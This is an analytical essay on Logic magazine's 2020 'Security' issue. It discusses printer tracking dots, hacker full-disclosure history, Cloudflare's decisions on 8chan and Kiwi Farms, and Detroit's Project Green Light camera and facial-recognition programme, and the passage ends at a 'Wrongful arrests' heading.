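# Logic Magazine's 2020 "Security" Issue on Surveillance, Policing and Military Technology

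## The magazine and its tenth issue

*Logic* is an American print magazine about technology, founded as an independent, left-wing project. Its tenth issue, from 2020, had the theme "Security". The word usually means keeping intruders out of computers in the technology industry, but it has a much broader meaning in politics, where governments invoke it to justify policing, border control and war. The issue's editors and contributors address both meanings. They hold that a security measure can protect some people while exposing others, and they want people to ask who is being protected whenever they hear the word.

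### Logic's history and politics

The writers Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel founded the magazine with others in 2016, and the first issue, "Intelligence", followed in 2017. According to *Logic(s) Magazine*, a project page from Incite, a research institute at Columbia University, the founders wanted to take technology journalism beyond product reviews. Each issue had a theme, usually a single word. The three issues after "Security" were "Care", "Commons" and "Distribution". The magazine published essays, reporting and long interviews, including some with anonymous employees of large technology companies.

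The magazine was open about its politics. Contributors asked who owned a technology, who profited from it and who did the work. The magazine published an argument that data extracted within a country should be owned in common by everyone who lives there, much as some states have nationalised their oil. It also gave space to union organisers in software companies and to campaigners against household debt. Near the end of the original run, the editors said they had tried to advance "the ruthless criticism of all that exists", a phrase from the young Karl Marx. The "Security" issue is therefore a work of criticism, and readers will mostly need other sources for a full defence of the companies and agencies it covers.

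In 2023 the magazine relaunched as *Logic(s)* in partnership with Incite. Incite promised three years of administrative and other support and described *Logic(s)* as the first technology magazine to work from "Black, Asian and queer vantage points". Incite lists the project's dates as 2023 to 2025, and the latest issue on its page is "Out of Place", from December 2024. In 2026 the *Logic(s)* shop still described the magazine as printing twice a year and sold Issue 10.

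### The editorial

The editors finished the issue just as the coronavirus pandemic reached the United States. Their editorial, *Meditations in an Emergency*, opens with a list of what was happening as they finished: cases surging in Europe, oil and share prices falling, a US senator in voluntary quarantine, and passengers leaving a cruise ship at the Port of Oakland. The editors call the ship the *Diamond Princess*, but it was the *Grand Princess*, which docked at Oakland on 9 March 2020, so they were writing in about the second week of March.

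The editorial presents the technology industry as having seen trouble coming. In February the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz cancelled staff travel to China and banned handshakes in its office. In early March Sequoia Capital, another investor in start-ups, warned in a memo that the virus would be the "black swan" of 2020, meaning a rare shock that few people plan for, and urged companies to prepare for leaner times. The editors contrast these early efforts to protect staff and money with the fact that in the same weeks prisoners in New York State were making hand sanitiser for other people at 65 cents an hour, far below any legal wage outside prison.

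After drawing that contrast, the editors ask of any claim about security what it is security from and whom it is for. They don't formally define the word, but they treat it as incomplete until both questions are answered. A camera on a housing estate, for example, may protect the landlord against vandals but make a tenant who is under it all day feel less safe. The editors add that some systems are most dangerous when people use them exactly as the designers intended.

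This last point conflicts with how people in computer security usually work. Computer security is the protection of software, networks and data against intrusion, theft and disruption. Its practitioners spend much of their time looking for vulnerabilities, flaws that let someone make a system do what its designers meant to prevent. Abuse is harm that someone does by using a technology as its makers built it, so repairing vulnerabilities does not prevent it. For example, a stalker can follow a former partner through an ordinary location-sharing feature without breaking into anything.

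This account of the issue draws on the editorial and on two essays whose closing lines place them in Issue 10. In "Hacking Security", Goerzen and Coleman, who study hackers, use the history of the computer-security industry to ask whom the industry protects. Mitch Anzuoni's "Tracing Paper" combines a history of secret codes in colour printing with an experiment on the author's own printed pages.

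The editors finished the issue during the pandemic, but neither essay mentions it. The essays also don't mention the protests of 2018 to 2020, in which employees of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies objected to their employers' work for the US military and immigration authorities. Like the editors, those employees asked whom a technology serves. But Goerzen and Coleman look mostly to outsiders, such as activists, civil rights groups and independent researchers, to put pressure on companies.

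### Terms for criticising surveillance

Surveillance capitalism, a term that comes up repeatedly in arguments over surveillance and policing, is a business model that profits from collecting data on people's behaviour in order to predict and influence it. The scholar Shoshana Zuboff made the term widely known with a 2019 book. In the usual example, a social media company records what its users read and click, uses the record to predict who will respond to an advertisement, and charges advertisers to reach those people. Since more use means more data and more advertising, the company also has a reason to design the service to keep people on it. Neither essay uses the term, but Goerzen and Coleman describe the incentive when they say that platforms funded by advertising promote whatever holds attention, including harmful material.

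Predictive policing uses past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. The forecast may be a map of streets to patrol or a list of people. Chicago police kept such a list, the Strategic Subject List, which became known as the "heat list".

An abolitionist here is someone who seeks to replace police, prisons and their technology rather than reform them. Suppose a police department's facial recognition software often misidentifies Black residents. A reformer might ask for a more accurate product, or for a rule against making arrests based on a match alone. An abolitionist would want the department to give up the software even if it made no mistakes, because in their view accurate identification still serves a harmful institution.

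### Secret codes on the printed page

Colour laser printers are a small example of the editors' point about systems that do harm while working as designed. In *Tracing Paper*, the writer and small-press publisher Mitch Anzuoni describes the pale yellow, almost invisible dots that these printers add to their pages. The dots form a grid known as a machine identification code, which records the date and time of printing and details of the printer. The grid repeats across the sheet, so an investigator can read it from a torn scrap.

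Much of the public knowledge about the code comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group whose researchers and volunteers deciphered part of the version on a popular Xerox printer, the DocuColor. It is a binary code in which each column of the grid stands for one number and the rows are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, from bottom to top. A column's number is the sum of the rows that contain a dot. In the minutes column, for example, dots in the rows worth 32, 4 and 1 mean 37 minutes past the hour. Seven rows can express any number from 0 to 127, which is enough for a minute, an hour or a day of the month. Columns 11 to 15 hold the printer's serial number, so dots worth 32 and 16 in column 11 give 48 as its first two digits. Other manufacturers arrange their dots differently (Canon's form a spiral), and Xerox later abandoned the pattern that the EFF had decoded.

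The code shows which printer was used and when the page was printed, but not who printed it. To trace a serial number to a suspect, the police need the manufacturer to tell them where the printer went, so the cooperation between governments and printer companies matters to Anzuoni as much as the dots do.

That cooperation was tested early, in 1971, when activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent newspapers copies of files that exposed COINTELPRO, the bureau's programme for sabotaging left-wing organisations. Xerox helped the FBI trace the copies to its model 660 and handed over a list of customers who leased one, but the company's leadership then refused to help further. The FBI put more than 200 agents on the case and never prosecuted anyone. Anzuoni calls Xerox's refusal the last stand of its kind and credits it with blocking the investigation.

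By the mid-1980s, the worry was that good colour copiers would let people without a printing press forge money. Japan's government was the first to require traceable codes, and Fuji-Xerox, a joint Japanese and American company, developed the yellow dots. The United States passed no such law, but industry insiders reported that American officials had let manufacturers know that printers without traceable marks might be hard to sell there. In 1993, central bankers and banknote printers from the G-10, a group of large economies, set up a committee on the threat from laser printers. A 1995 committee memo describes tracing forged notes to a particular copier, and according to a 1998 report, manufacturers would continue to help identify machines at no extra cost. None of the major manufacturers told its customers about the marks.

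The public learned of the dots in 2004, when the Dutch journalist Wilbert de Vries reported that railway police in the Netherlands were using them to pursue a gang that forged train tickets. Xerox then admitted to the codes and presented them as a feature that made printouts more secure. In 2008 the European Union's commissioner for justice wrote that such tracking "may give rise to the violation of fundamental human rights", including privacy, though no court had found a violation.

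Xerox's defence and the commissioner's warning can both be right, because they concern different people's security. The dots help protect central banks and railway companies from forgers, but they also make it easier to find a person who prints a leaflet or leaks a document. Anzuoni opens with Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA) who in 2017 printed a classified report on Russian hacking and mailed it to the news site The Intercept. Journalists there sent the NSA scans of the pages, including the dots, to verify the report, and the government announced Winner's arrest within hours of publication. The case is weak evidence of what the dots can do, because neither the Justice Department nor the FBI mentioned them in announcing the arrest. The belief that they helped comes from outside security experts, who also knew of other evidence against Winner.

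A better argument for the manufacturers than the one Xerox gave is that a tracing code works best on forgers who do not know about it. Later events support this. In 2018 researchers at the Technical University of Dresden released a free toolkit, DEDA, after analysing more than a thousand printouts from over a hundred printers and finding four grid patterns in use across eighteen manufacturers. The toolkit lets people decode the dots, obscure them or replace them with a pattern of their own, and counterfeiters can get it as easily as whistleblowers can. But the secrecy also kept millions of buyers from knowing what their printers did, and because the American arrangement rested on informal pressure, no law specified which crimes justified tracing a page.

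Anzuoni tried the toolkit at home. Scans of books and magazines from Anzuoni's own press, including a visual essay on political resistance in Hong Kong, had shown dots on nearly everything. The tools for hiding the dots and making new patterns ran without trouble, but the decoder found nothing on pages from two Xerox machines, even after an ultraviolet lamp had revealed dots on one of them. Anzuoni suggests that the companies may have changed their codes after the publicity, or that the toolkit's developers may never have catalogued these. Two sheets of paper are too few to settle which explanation is right, but they show a practical risk for anyone who relies on the toolkit, because a page may carry a code that the decoder misses.

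The essay ends by claiming that the reasoning behind the dots laid the foundation for the hidden tracking now common on the internet. Its history supports a more modest claim, that printers and websites both record people without their consent and that companies call the result harmless or helpful in both cases. But the essay doesn't show that the web's advertising trackers developed from the work of the printer committees, and the motives differ. Advertising companies make money from what they learn about people, while the printer companies cooperated in return for continued access to the American market, and the information was for the police. The dots are therefore a better example of state surveillance through a consumer product than of surveillance capitalism.

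## Computer security and the question of whom it protects

Goerzen and Coleman open "Hacking Security" with an August 2019 keynote by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook. He was speaking at the USENIX Security Symposium, an academic conference where researchers mostly present new ways to break or repair computer systems. Stamos told the audience that the great majority of people harmed by technology are victims of abuse, "the technically correct use of the products we build, to cause harm". He showed a slide of a triangle with a small tip labelled "InfoSec", for information security, and a broad base labelled "Abuse", and said that everyone in the room had dedicated their lives to the tip.

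Stamos had made the same complaint in an earlier keynote at the Black Hat conference, according to the security news site Threatpost. In *Abusability Testing* (January 2019), the privacy researcher Ashkan Soltani had also asked engineers to consider how people might use their technology for harm. Goerzen and Coleman agree with Stamos, who proposed that security specialists work with social scientists and with the communities that suffer abuse, but they think outsiders must also be able to change what counts as a security problem. They use the history of hacking to argue that outsiders have done so before.

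### Vulnerabilities and abuse

*Fighting the Forever War*, a textbook draft by Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn, separates hacking from abuse by asking whether anyone broke a technical control. A hacker who manipulates a social network's database to extract private records has exploited a vulnerability. Sending someone a threat through the same network is abuse, because the system works correctly when it stores the message accurately and shows it to the right person. The fake American accounts that Russian operators ran on Facebook around the 2016 election were also abuse, although the same campaign used hacking elsewhere.

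Goerzen and Coleman's own example is the massacre of Muslims at prayer in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. The gunman, who killed 51 people, streamed the first 17 minutes on Facebook and posted the link on 8chan, a largely unmoderated forum that white supremacists favoured. The link had spaces in it, so readers had to reassemble it by hand and Facebook could not easily see that they were coming from 8chan. Goerzen and Coleman also speculate that Facebook's software mistook the footage for a video game because it came from a head-mounted camera. None of these tricks required breaking into anything, so Facebook could have fixed every vulnerability it had and still have broadcast the killings.

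Stamos estimated the triangle's proportions from experience, not from a count of victims. In *A KEYNOTE REVIEW*, the security researcher Dave Aitel (2019) objected to a later version of the talk, arguing that many skilled attackers use only zero-days, flaws for which no fix exists yet, and that victims can fail to notice for decades. He thought a single good zero-day could bring down a society. This is a fair objection to using the triangle to set budgets, because everyday harm is a poor guide to rare disasters, but it doesn't affect the distinction between a vulnerability and abuse.

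### The campaign against Microsoft

When hackers reported flaws in the mid-1990s, software companies often replied that the flaws were only "theoretical". The companies told their customers that the hackers were the danger. This protected the companies' reputations but left their users exposed.

Some hackers responded by publishing the flaws they found. *From subversives to CEOs*, an article Goerzen and Coleman adapted from their later research, describes the role of Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin founded in November 1993. Carnegie Mellon University's Computer Emergency Response Team already issued warnings, but its staff processed each report first and could leave out the details. On Bugtraq, anyone could post the full details of a flaw, a practice supporters called full disclosure. System administrators could then check their own machines for the flaw the same day.

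Microsoft became the main target. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released pwdump, a tool that let anyone with administrator access copy the scrambled passwords of every user on a Windows NT machine. Microsoft, which was selling NT as more secure than Unix, replied that the tool revealed no flaw and only showed the importance of guarding administrator accounts. The L0pht, a group of Boston hackers whose slogan was to "make the theoretical practical", followed with a program that recovered Windows passwords. Another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, released Back Orifice, which let even unskilled people take control of someone else's computer. These tools made it hard for Microsoft to call the danger imaginary, because anyone could download a working attack.

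The security developer Marcus Ranum argued in *the network police blotter* that full disclosure was reckless, because it armed hordes of unskilled attackers and made many people miserable in the name of improving security. Both sides had a point, because disclosure did not protect everyone equally. An administrator who read Bugtraq every morning could act on a new flaw at once, while a small business without such an administrator was easier to attack until a fix arrived.

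The hackers largely got their way. In July 1997, Microsoft employees had dinner in Las Vegas with three of the company's fiercest critics. One of them, Peiter "Mudge" Zatko of the L0pht, nearly walked out after about seven minutes. By 2002, Bill Gates was calling security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company later hired hackers to help. Researchers and software companies agreed on coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher keeps a flaw private until the company has fixed it, unless the company fails to take responsibility.

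"Hacking Security" credits the hackers' aggression for much of the technical security that people now have. A later article by the same writers gives more weight to other causes, including the dotcom boom, the Year 2000 computer problem and the attacks of 11 September 2001, all of which brought money and government interest to the field. The hackers' campaign had made them credible experts by the time the money arrived, but it is hard to know whether shaming alone would have changed Microsoft.

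The authors think the hackers lost their independence when they took the jobs. In 2000 the L0pht merged with @stake, a new security firm founded partly to profit from the group's talents, which later employed Stamos. The authors leave out an episode at @stake that fits their argument well. In 2003 the firm fired its chief technology officer, Dan Geer, after he co-wrote a public report criticising the security risks of monopoly in the software market, as Robin Miller reported in *Strong reactions to CCIA security report give it added credibility*.

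### Hackers who stayed outside

Other hackers did not want to join the industry. In the 1990s a collective called the Electronic Disturbance Theater built FloodNet, a tool that let many people overwhelm a website with traffic at once so that ordinary visitors could not reach it. The group used these denial-of-service attacks on Mexican and American government sites to draw attention to the Zapatistas, an Indigenous rebel movement in southern Mexico. In computer security terms the governments were the victims, but the protesters thought the people threatened by the Mexican government had a better claim to protection.

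The anti-security movement began in the late 1990s and grew in the early 2000s. Its members opposed both the security industry and the practice of publishing vulnerabilities, and many believed that only underground hackers should know how to exploit a flaw. Some urged their peers to hack security professionals, and these attacks succeeded so often that the professionals came to see being hacked as a rite of passage. Goerzen and Coleman call this outlook aristocratic and don't recommend it, but they take from it a doubt about the industry's basic assumption that finding and reporting a flaw makes everybody safer. The benefit depends on who receives the report and what they do with it. Around 2010, an offshoot of the hacktivist network Anonymous took the name AntiSec and began stealing and publishing documents from governments and companies. AntiSec's complaint was that these organisations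 used security technology to extend surveillance, not that they neglected security.

Citizen Lab, a research group founded at the University of Toronto in 2001, uses the security industry's methods to protect activists and journalists, whose most likely attacker may be a government. Its researchers audit software, test systems by attacking them and draw up threat models, which list who might attack someone and how. Companies pay for the same work to protect their own systems. Goerzen and Coleman call Citizen Lab's work digital security, and use it to argue that the same skills produce different results depending on whose fears take priority.

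Citizen Lab also suspected that private security companies were selling hacking tools to governments that used them to violate human rights. A hacktivist known as Phineas Fisher then broke into such companies, most famously Gamma Group in 2014 and Hacking Team in 2015, and published their documents and source code. The leaks gave the public evidence for this suspicion. They are also the most concrete example of security for some people making others less secure. A government can buy a way to exploit a flaw in a dissident's phone and call the purchase a security measure, even though the flaw endangers the dissident.

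A defender of the technical definition can accept all of this. Spyware breaks into a phone, so the dissident has suffered an ordinary failure of computer security, and the remedy is to repair the flaw. The episode is evidence that part of the industry serves the wrong customers, but it doesn't show that the industry defines security wrongly. Showing that would require a case in which the technical protection works perfectly and people are worse off as a result.

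### Cloudflare and 8chan

Their example is Cloudflare, an American company that stands between websites and their visitors. It keeps copies of a site's pages on its own computers around the world and absorbs denial-of-service attacks before they reach the site. In 2019 more than 19 million internet properties used it, including 8chan. Many people wanted 8chan offline, and some had the means to attack it, but they could not take it down while Cloudflare protected it.

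Security specialists commonly define their goals as confidentiality, integrity and availability, which mean keeping information secret, unaltered and accessible to those entitled to it. A denial-of-service attack targets availability. Cloudflare kept 8chan online despite illegal attempts to bring it down, so its protection was a success by this standard, which does not take into account what users did with the site.

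Goerzen and Coleman treat the users' conduct as part of the question. People on 8chan celebrated the Christchurch killings, and keeping their forum online made other communities less safe. In *Entanglements and Exploits*, Goerzen, Watkins and Lim (2019) had already proposed an academic version of this idea, "sociotechnical security", which extends security to cover threats that communities face from the way people and technical systems interact.

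Even people who disliked 8chan disagreed about who should act. After the Christchurch attack, the security journalist Patrick Gray argued on the podcast *Risky Business* that Cloudflare, as a private company, should just drop the site. Stamos hesitated. He pointed out that Cloudflare had removed Islamic State material only when legally required to, and he wanted companies to adopt general standards first.

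Cloudflare dropped 8chan in August 2019, less than two weeks before Stamos's keynote. By then the suspects in two more shootings, at a synagogue in Poway, California, and a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, appeared to have posted on the forum. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, called the site "lawless by design" but added that a private company had no political legitimacy to decide which content was good or bad. He also expected the ban to fail, writing, "We've solved our own problem, but we haven't solved the Internet's." The Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site that Cloudflare had dropped in 2017, had quickly returned with a competitor's help.

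### The business model as a vulnerability

Goerzen and Coleman suggest that in many cases "the business model itself might be the foundational vulnerability". They have in mind the influence of advertising on social media companies. Managers set targets for clicks, shares and time spent, engineers adjust the ranking software to meet them, and propagandists can let the company distribute their material. The company's security researchers can do little about this because it hired them to find technical flaws, not to question the product.

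The claim is wrong if taken literally, since ranking software that promotes popular posts is doing what its designers intended, but it works better as an analogy. An attacker who exploits a software flaw and a propagandist who exploits a ranking formula both take advantage of a choice that the company made and could change. In either case, the company may delay the change because it costs money.

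Stamos's experience supports the analogy. Stamos and colleagues write that companies closely track monthly users and time spent but neglect measures such as how common hate speech is. In a fictional teaching example, they describe a chief executive who launches a video feature before the safety teams feel ready because a quarterly call with investors is coming up. Stamos has also blamed size and secrecy, according to Boing Boing's *Alex Stamos on the security problems of the platforms' content moderation* (2019). But the theory fits Facebook much better than Cloudflare, which sells protection rather than attention and most of whose customers pay nothing. Cloudflare protected 8chan because of a belief about what infrastructure companies should do, so the theory doesn't explain its main example.

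If the harmful feature is also the profitable one, advice from inside the company is unlikely to be enough. The article therefore argues for confrontation, with outsiders making harm as hard to ignore as the L0pht made weak passwords. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that advertisers on Facebook could hide housing advertisements from particular groups. The computer scientist Jeanna Matthews and colleagues reverse-engineered DNA-testing software used in criminal trials and found that it tended to produce false matches. Elizabeth Warren's presidential campaign ran a deliberately false advertisement on Facebook to embarrass the company for not checking political ones. ProPublica's work comes closest to the 1990s model, because it demonstrated a specific failure that Facebook could fix and others could retest.

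### The case for a narrow definition

Most abuse is harder to demonstrate than a security vulnerability. An engineer can test a claim about a vulnerability by running the attack, installing the fix and running the attack again, and others will get the same result whatever they think of the company. Stamos and colleagues admit that their field lacks good measures of harm and almost never has a perfectly right answer. For example, reading private messages helps moderators catch predators but reduces everyone else's privacy. Facebook used to plot each kind of abuse on a grid by the severity of the harm and the product's share of responsibility. Such a grid helps a company set priorities, but someone still has to decide where each item goes, and people with different politics will place the same item differently.

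A definition that depends on such judgements is easier to misuse. A government that calls its critics extremists can use Goerzen and Coleman's reasoning to argue that the critics' websites make the public less secure and should lose their protection.

Cloudflare reports that something like this happened. Prince and Starzak wrote in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, a policy statement of 31 August 2022, that after the company dropped the Daily Stormer and 8chan, authoritarian governments made far more demands that it drop human rights organisations, often quoting its own justification. They gave no figures and named no governments, so outsiders cannot check the claim. If it is true, it is the most serious objection to the authors' position, because the people who lost out were those the authors most want to protect.

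Prince and Starzak compared dropping a site so that others can attack it to a fire department refusing to save the homes of people of bad character. They added that a telephone company doesn't cut off a customer for saying racist things. The comparisons are imperfect because a fire department is usually a public body answerable to elected officials, while Cloudflare is a private company that chose for itself how much power to use. It also isn't fully neutral, since it refuses security services to sanctioned organisations and to sites with child sexual abuse material. Prince and Starzak answer that the law sets these limits and Cloudflare only follows them.

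Broad protection also creates problems that a purely technical specialist would recognise. Spamhaus, a group that tracks spam and other online abuse, found criminal services using Cloudflare's network. Some of them sold denial-of-service attacks, so Cloudflare was helping to protect businesses that carried out the kind of attack it defends against.

### Kiwi Farms

On 3 September 2022, three days after Prince and Starzak published their rule, Cloudflare broke it by blocking Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for stalking and harassment. When the rule was published, the transgender streamer Clara Sorrenti was already leading a campaign to make Cloudflare drop the site, Fortune (2022) reported. In *Blocking Kiwifarms*, Prince explained that threats on the forum had grown into an emergency over the previous 48 hours and that the police were moving too slowly. He denied acting directly because of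 the campaign and insisted that the policy still stood. He also wrote that Cloudflare should have waited for legal process with the Daily Stormer and 8chan, in effect disowning the decision that Goerzen and Coleman thought overdue.

This episode counts against a purely technical definition of security. Prince still wanted everyone to be protected from attack, but in this case keeping a site online seemed more dangerous than withdrawing its protection.

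It also exposes a weakness in the case for confrontation. Prince said the forum's users became more aggressive as the campaign against them grew, and he feared that the block might make matters worse. The site stayed reachable for the moment through a Russian address, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare blocks trans harassment forum Kiwi Farms*, so Cloudflare had ended only its own part in the harm. Prince asked for a procedure that would let infrastructure companies work quickly with legal authorities when lives are at risk. Such a procedure would be consistent with the authors' view that someone must weigh a site's availability against people's safety, and would give the decision to someone with more legitimacy than a chief executive.

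### Later research and practice

Since the essay, Goerzen and Coleman have worked mostly on the history of computer security. *Wearing Many Hats*, their January 2022 report based on dozens of interviews, describes how hackers of the 1990s became trusted professionals. It leaves open the question of "security for whom and from what", which is close to what the magazine's editors had asked. The security specialist Adam Shostack, who was present for much of this history, praised the report in a post of the same name on the Shostack + Friends Blog, but corrected its claim that the surveillance and targeting of activists received serious attention only later. The cypherpunks, who promoted encryption as a defence against governments, were working on those dangers in the mid-1990s, and many of them were also hackers. Concern about whom security serves is therefore older than the report's chronology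 implies.

Coleman's *CV* (2026) lists a 2023 article comparing Anonymous with the far right and the QAnon conspiracy movement. It also lists talks on how the hack-and-leak, Phineas Fisher's method, spread from public-interest hacking to ransomware attacks, in which criminals extort money. People with no public purpose can evidently use the same methods that outsiders use to put pressure on companies.

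Large platforms now handle abuse through departments usually called trust and safety. Stamos and colleagues, whose draft runs to 2025, describe teams of policy writers, moderators, engineers, investigators and lawyers. Many of these departments grew out of customer support and kept its measures of success, such as how fast staff reply, which are poor measures of how much harassment users suffer. Some practices come from computer security, such as red teaming, in which staff use a new product as an abuser would, increasingly before its release. Stamos and colleagues also report that companies commonly focus most of their effort on rich countries and on languages their executives speak, although most users live elsewhere.

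The boundary between the two fields is still in dispute. Vuorinen (2026) argues that official standards treat human and technical security as separate when the two are inseparable in practice, but does not want to abolish the categories. Under Cloudflare's *Our approach to abuse*, the company's response still depends on which service a site uses.

In the United States, most of what companies do against abuse is voluntary, so they can reduce it. In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme. It would also focus its automated systems on illegal and severe violations, and act on lesser ones only after someone reported them. Meta said the changes would reduce mistakes and allow more speech. Users who had relied on the systems to catch harassment early now had to see and report it themselves.

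## Police, border and military technology as a source of safety or danger

The dispute over Cloudflare was about whom a private company chose to protect. When the police make a similar choice, the people who lose out may also face arrest. Logic's editors discuss policing in only two sentences of their editorial. They write that privately owned cameras are unlikely to make all of a city's residents safer when facial recognition software constantly scans the footage. They then quote an activist interviewed in the issue: "Feeling watched is not the same as feeling seen."

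The activist is very probably Tawana Petty, a poet and organiser from Detroit. Her online list of press coverage (Petty, 2023) includes an interview titled "Safe or Just Surveilled?", and she was a prominent critic of Project Green Light, a Detroit police programme that largely fits the editors' description. Detroit is therefore a good place to test their claim. The editorial and the two essays do not cover borders or predictive policing, and only briefly cover military work and surveillance contracts.

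### Military work and surveillance contracts

In their account of hackers turning professional, Goerzen and Coleman write that several began advising the American government and armed forces after the attacks of September 2001. Zatko, the L0pht member who had nearly walked out on Microsoft, studied national security threats for a government contractor and then managed cybersecurity research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Goerzen and Coleman claim that such jobs made hackers less willing to confront powerful institutions, but not that the work hurt anyone.

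Zatko's later career is evidence against this, because he was apparently still willing to confront a former employer after years of work for the Pentagon. In 2022, after Twitter had fired him as its head of security, he sent American regulators and Congress a long complaint about the company's security failures.

The editorial also reports that Palantir and Clearview AI were bidding to sell governments software for tracking infected people and their contacts. Palantir makes data analysis software for intelligence agencies and armed forces, among others, and Clearview built a facial recognition service from photographs it collected from the web. The editors saw the bids as powerful firms taking advantage of an emergency. The US health department did use Palantir's software for HHS Protect, a national data system for the pandemic, but that system mostly pooled figures on cases, tests and hospital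 beds, which is much less intrusive than tracking individuals.

### How Project Green Light works

Detroit's police started Project Green Light in 2016 at eight petrol stations. By June 2020 the programme had added nearly 700 cameras and mobile devices, according to Stanford PACS's notice for an online event, *Legitimizing True Safety* (2020). Participating businesses pay for their own cameras and agree to send the footage to the police, who watch it around the clock at a Real-Time Crime Center. A flashing green light and a sign outside alert passers-by to the cameras. Public Seminar lists the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and several large local companies as partners, and says Detroit's police also use software to model crime "hot spots".

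Sojourners' *Tracked But Not Seen* reports that most of the cameras are in residential neighbourhoods, on petrol stations, bars, churches and clinics. Downtown, the billionaire Dan Gilbert has a separate system that covers more than 100 buildings and sends footage to his own security centre and the police.

The police later added a second system, facial recognition. In 2017 the city signed a three-year contract worth about a million dollars with DataWorks Plus, a software company in South Carolina. To run a search, an investigator takes a still image of a suspect from video, whether from a Green Light camera or another source. The software measures features of the face and turns the measurements into a template. Atlas of Surveillance's *Detroit Real-Time Crime Center* explains that the software then compares this template with others made from a pool of images, such as police mugshots. It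 produces a list of people who look similar, and an examiner decides whether to pass any of them to a detective.

The contract also covered a more intrusive method, in which software checks faces in live video as people walk past. Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology drew attention to this in *America Under Watch*, a May 2019 report by Clare Garvie and Laura Moy. City officials called the report "completely false and misleading" and denied using live facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit officials deny police use real-time facial recognition with city surveillance network*, which also cites Wired reporting that the city was not using the feature. Both sides could be right, because the city had bought the feature but said it had not used it.

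The dispute bears on the editorial's description of footage that software scans constantly. If the editorial was describing Detroit, its description fits the system the city had bought, but not how police used it. Police staff watched the cameras all day, but the software searched for a face only when an investigator submitted one.

The city had not been open about the connection between the two systems. According to Security Today (2019), Garvie and Moy found that nothing the city gave to prospective business partners mentioned facial recognition. A shopkeeper could therefore join to discourage robberies without knowing that the police might run customers' faces through a database. Local researchers were among the first to publicise the link, in the June 2019 report *A Critical Summary of Detroit's Project Green Light and its Greater Context* (Urban, Yesh-Brochstein and colleagues, 2019).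 Petty was one of the report's four researchers.

Residents spoke against the programme that month at a meeting of the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees the department. The board put off a decision on facial recognition, then in September 2019 approved a policy that banned live use and restricted searches of still images to violent crimes and home invasions. The policy also required a second examiner and a supervisor to agree with a match before a detective could use it as a lead.

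### Petty's distinction between safety and surveillance

The line in the editorial is short, but Petty has explained the idea elsewhere. According to a description of her 2020 fellowship project from Stanford CCSRE, a centre for the study of race and ethnicity, a "centuries long conflation between safety and security" has limited how people respond to social problems, and the public has come to treat safety and surveillance as the same thing. The magazine's editors want to widen the meaning of "security" until it includes everyone, while Petty uses "safety" for that wider meaning and associates security with being watched.

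Petty later described surveillance as a shift among neighbours from "seeing one another" to "watching one another". She was speaking in a Martin Luther King Day broadcast from WNYC Studios, recorded after she had joined the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. On this view, seeing a neighbour means knowing them well enough to notice when they need help, whereas a camera operator watches them for signs of a crime.

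Petty and other local critics also argue that the surveillance makes people less safe. *Green Lights, Cameras, Distraction*, the editorial in a 2019 special issue of the Detroit magazine Riverwise, accused city officials of quietly expanding a programme that "endangers all Detroiters". In *Why Detroit Must Ban Facial Recognition*, a July 2020 column in Deadline Detroit, Petty wrote that residents live in "a perpetual lineup". The phrase describes searches of still images fairly well, as well as live scanning, because everyone whose photograph is in the database is a candidate in every search, including people who were nowhere near the crime. A database can include millions of people, compared with perhaps half a dozen in a traditional police line-up.

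### The case for the cameras

Defenders of Green Light point to the level of violence in Detroit. The columnist Mitch Miller (2024) wrote that the city's violent crime rate was nearly five times the national average, and that privacy seems abstract to people who live with murders and carjackings. According to Miller, many residents will support anything that might help. But Miller also wrote that facial recognition has had mixed results, and called for tougher conventional policing.

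Some residents do feel safer. In an episode of the criminal justice podcast 70 Million, the reporter Sonia Paul spoke to a 57-year-old resident whose brother, about eight years older, wants to stop when he sees a green light because he feels safe there. Petty can reply that feeling safe is different from being safe, but the same distinction applies to feeling watched and being in danger. The brother's experience deserves the same weight as that of a resident who feels uneasy about the cameras.

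The police expect the programme to reduce crime because its lights and signs warn potential offenders that someone is watching, and its live video lets officers respond sooner. Facial recognition can give detectives a name when they have only a picture. In November 2017 the department said it would use the software only to investigate violent crimes, according to My TechDecisions' *Detroit to Add Facial Recognition to Surveillance Program* (2017). Supporters add that nobody is convicted on a match alone, an argument that Notre Dame's Ethics at Work takes from Amy Harmon's New York Times article *As Cameras Track Detroit's Residents, a Debate Ensues Over Racial Bias*.

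This argument is reasonable, because a detective with a clear picture of a gunman still has to identify the person, and older methods, such as showing the picture to the public or asking informants, also produce mistakes.

### Whether crime fell

On its website, the city credited the programme with a fall in violent crime of about a quarter across participating sites, and of about half at the first eight, compared with 2015. These before-and-after figures have no comparison group, so they can't show that the cameras caused the fall. The first sites were all-night petrol stations, in a city worried about crime at such places. If a site joins after an unusually bad year, crime there will probably fall the next year even without cameras. With only eight sites, a few incidents can also change the percentage a lot.

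A better test would compare participating businesses with similar ones that did not join, and check whether offenders had moved to nearby places. It would also need to account for how cameras can increase the number of crimes police record, because staff see incidents that nobody would have reported.

A headline in Petty's list of coverage reports that Detroit's police chief defended Project Greenlight after the US Department of Justice called it "ineffective". That judgement is about crime rates, so the cameras could still have helped detectives solve particular cases. The organisers of the Stanford PACS event went further and said there was no evidence that the programme had made neighbourhoods safer, though the city's own figures are weak evidence that it had. Legal scholars were still examining the programme's efficacy in 2025, and *Stopping the Green Light* (Roennecke, 2025) has a section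 on it.

According to 70 Million, businesses that take part can expect a quicker response from the police. Unless the department has officers to spare, a faster response at one address may mean a slower one elsewhere, perhaps at the home of someone who cannot pay for priority. The editors' question of whom security is for therefore applies even if every camera works well.

### Wrongful arrests

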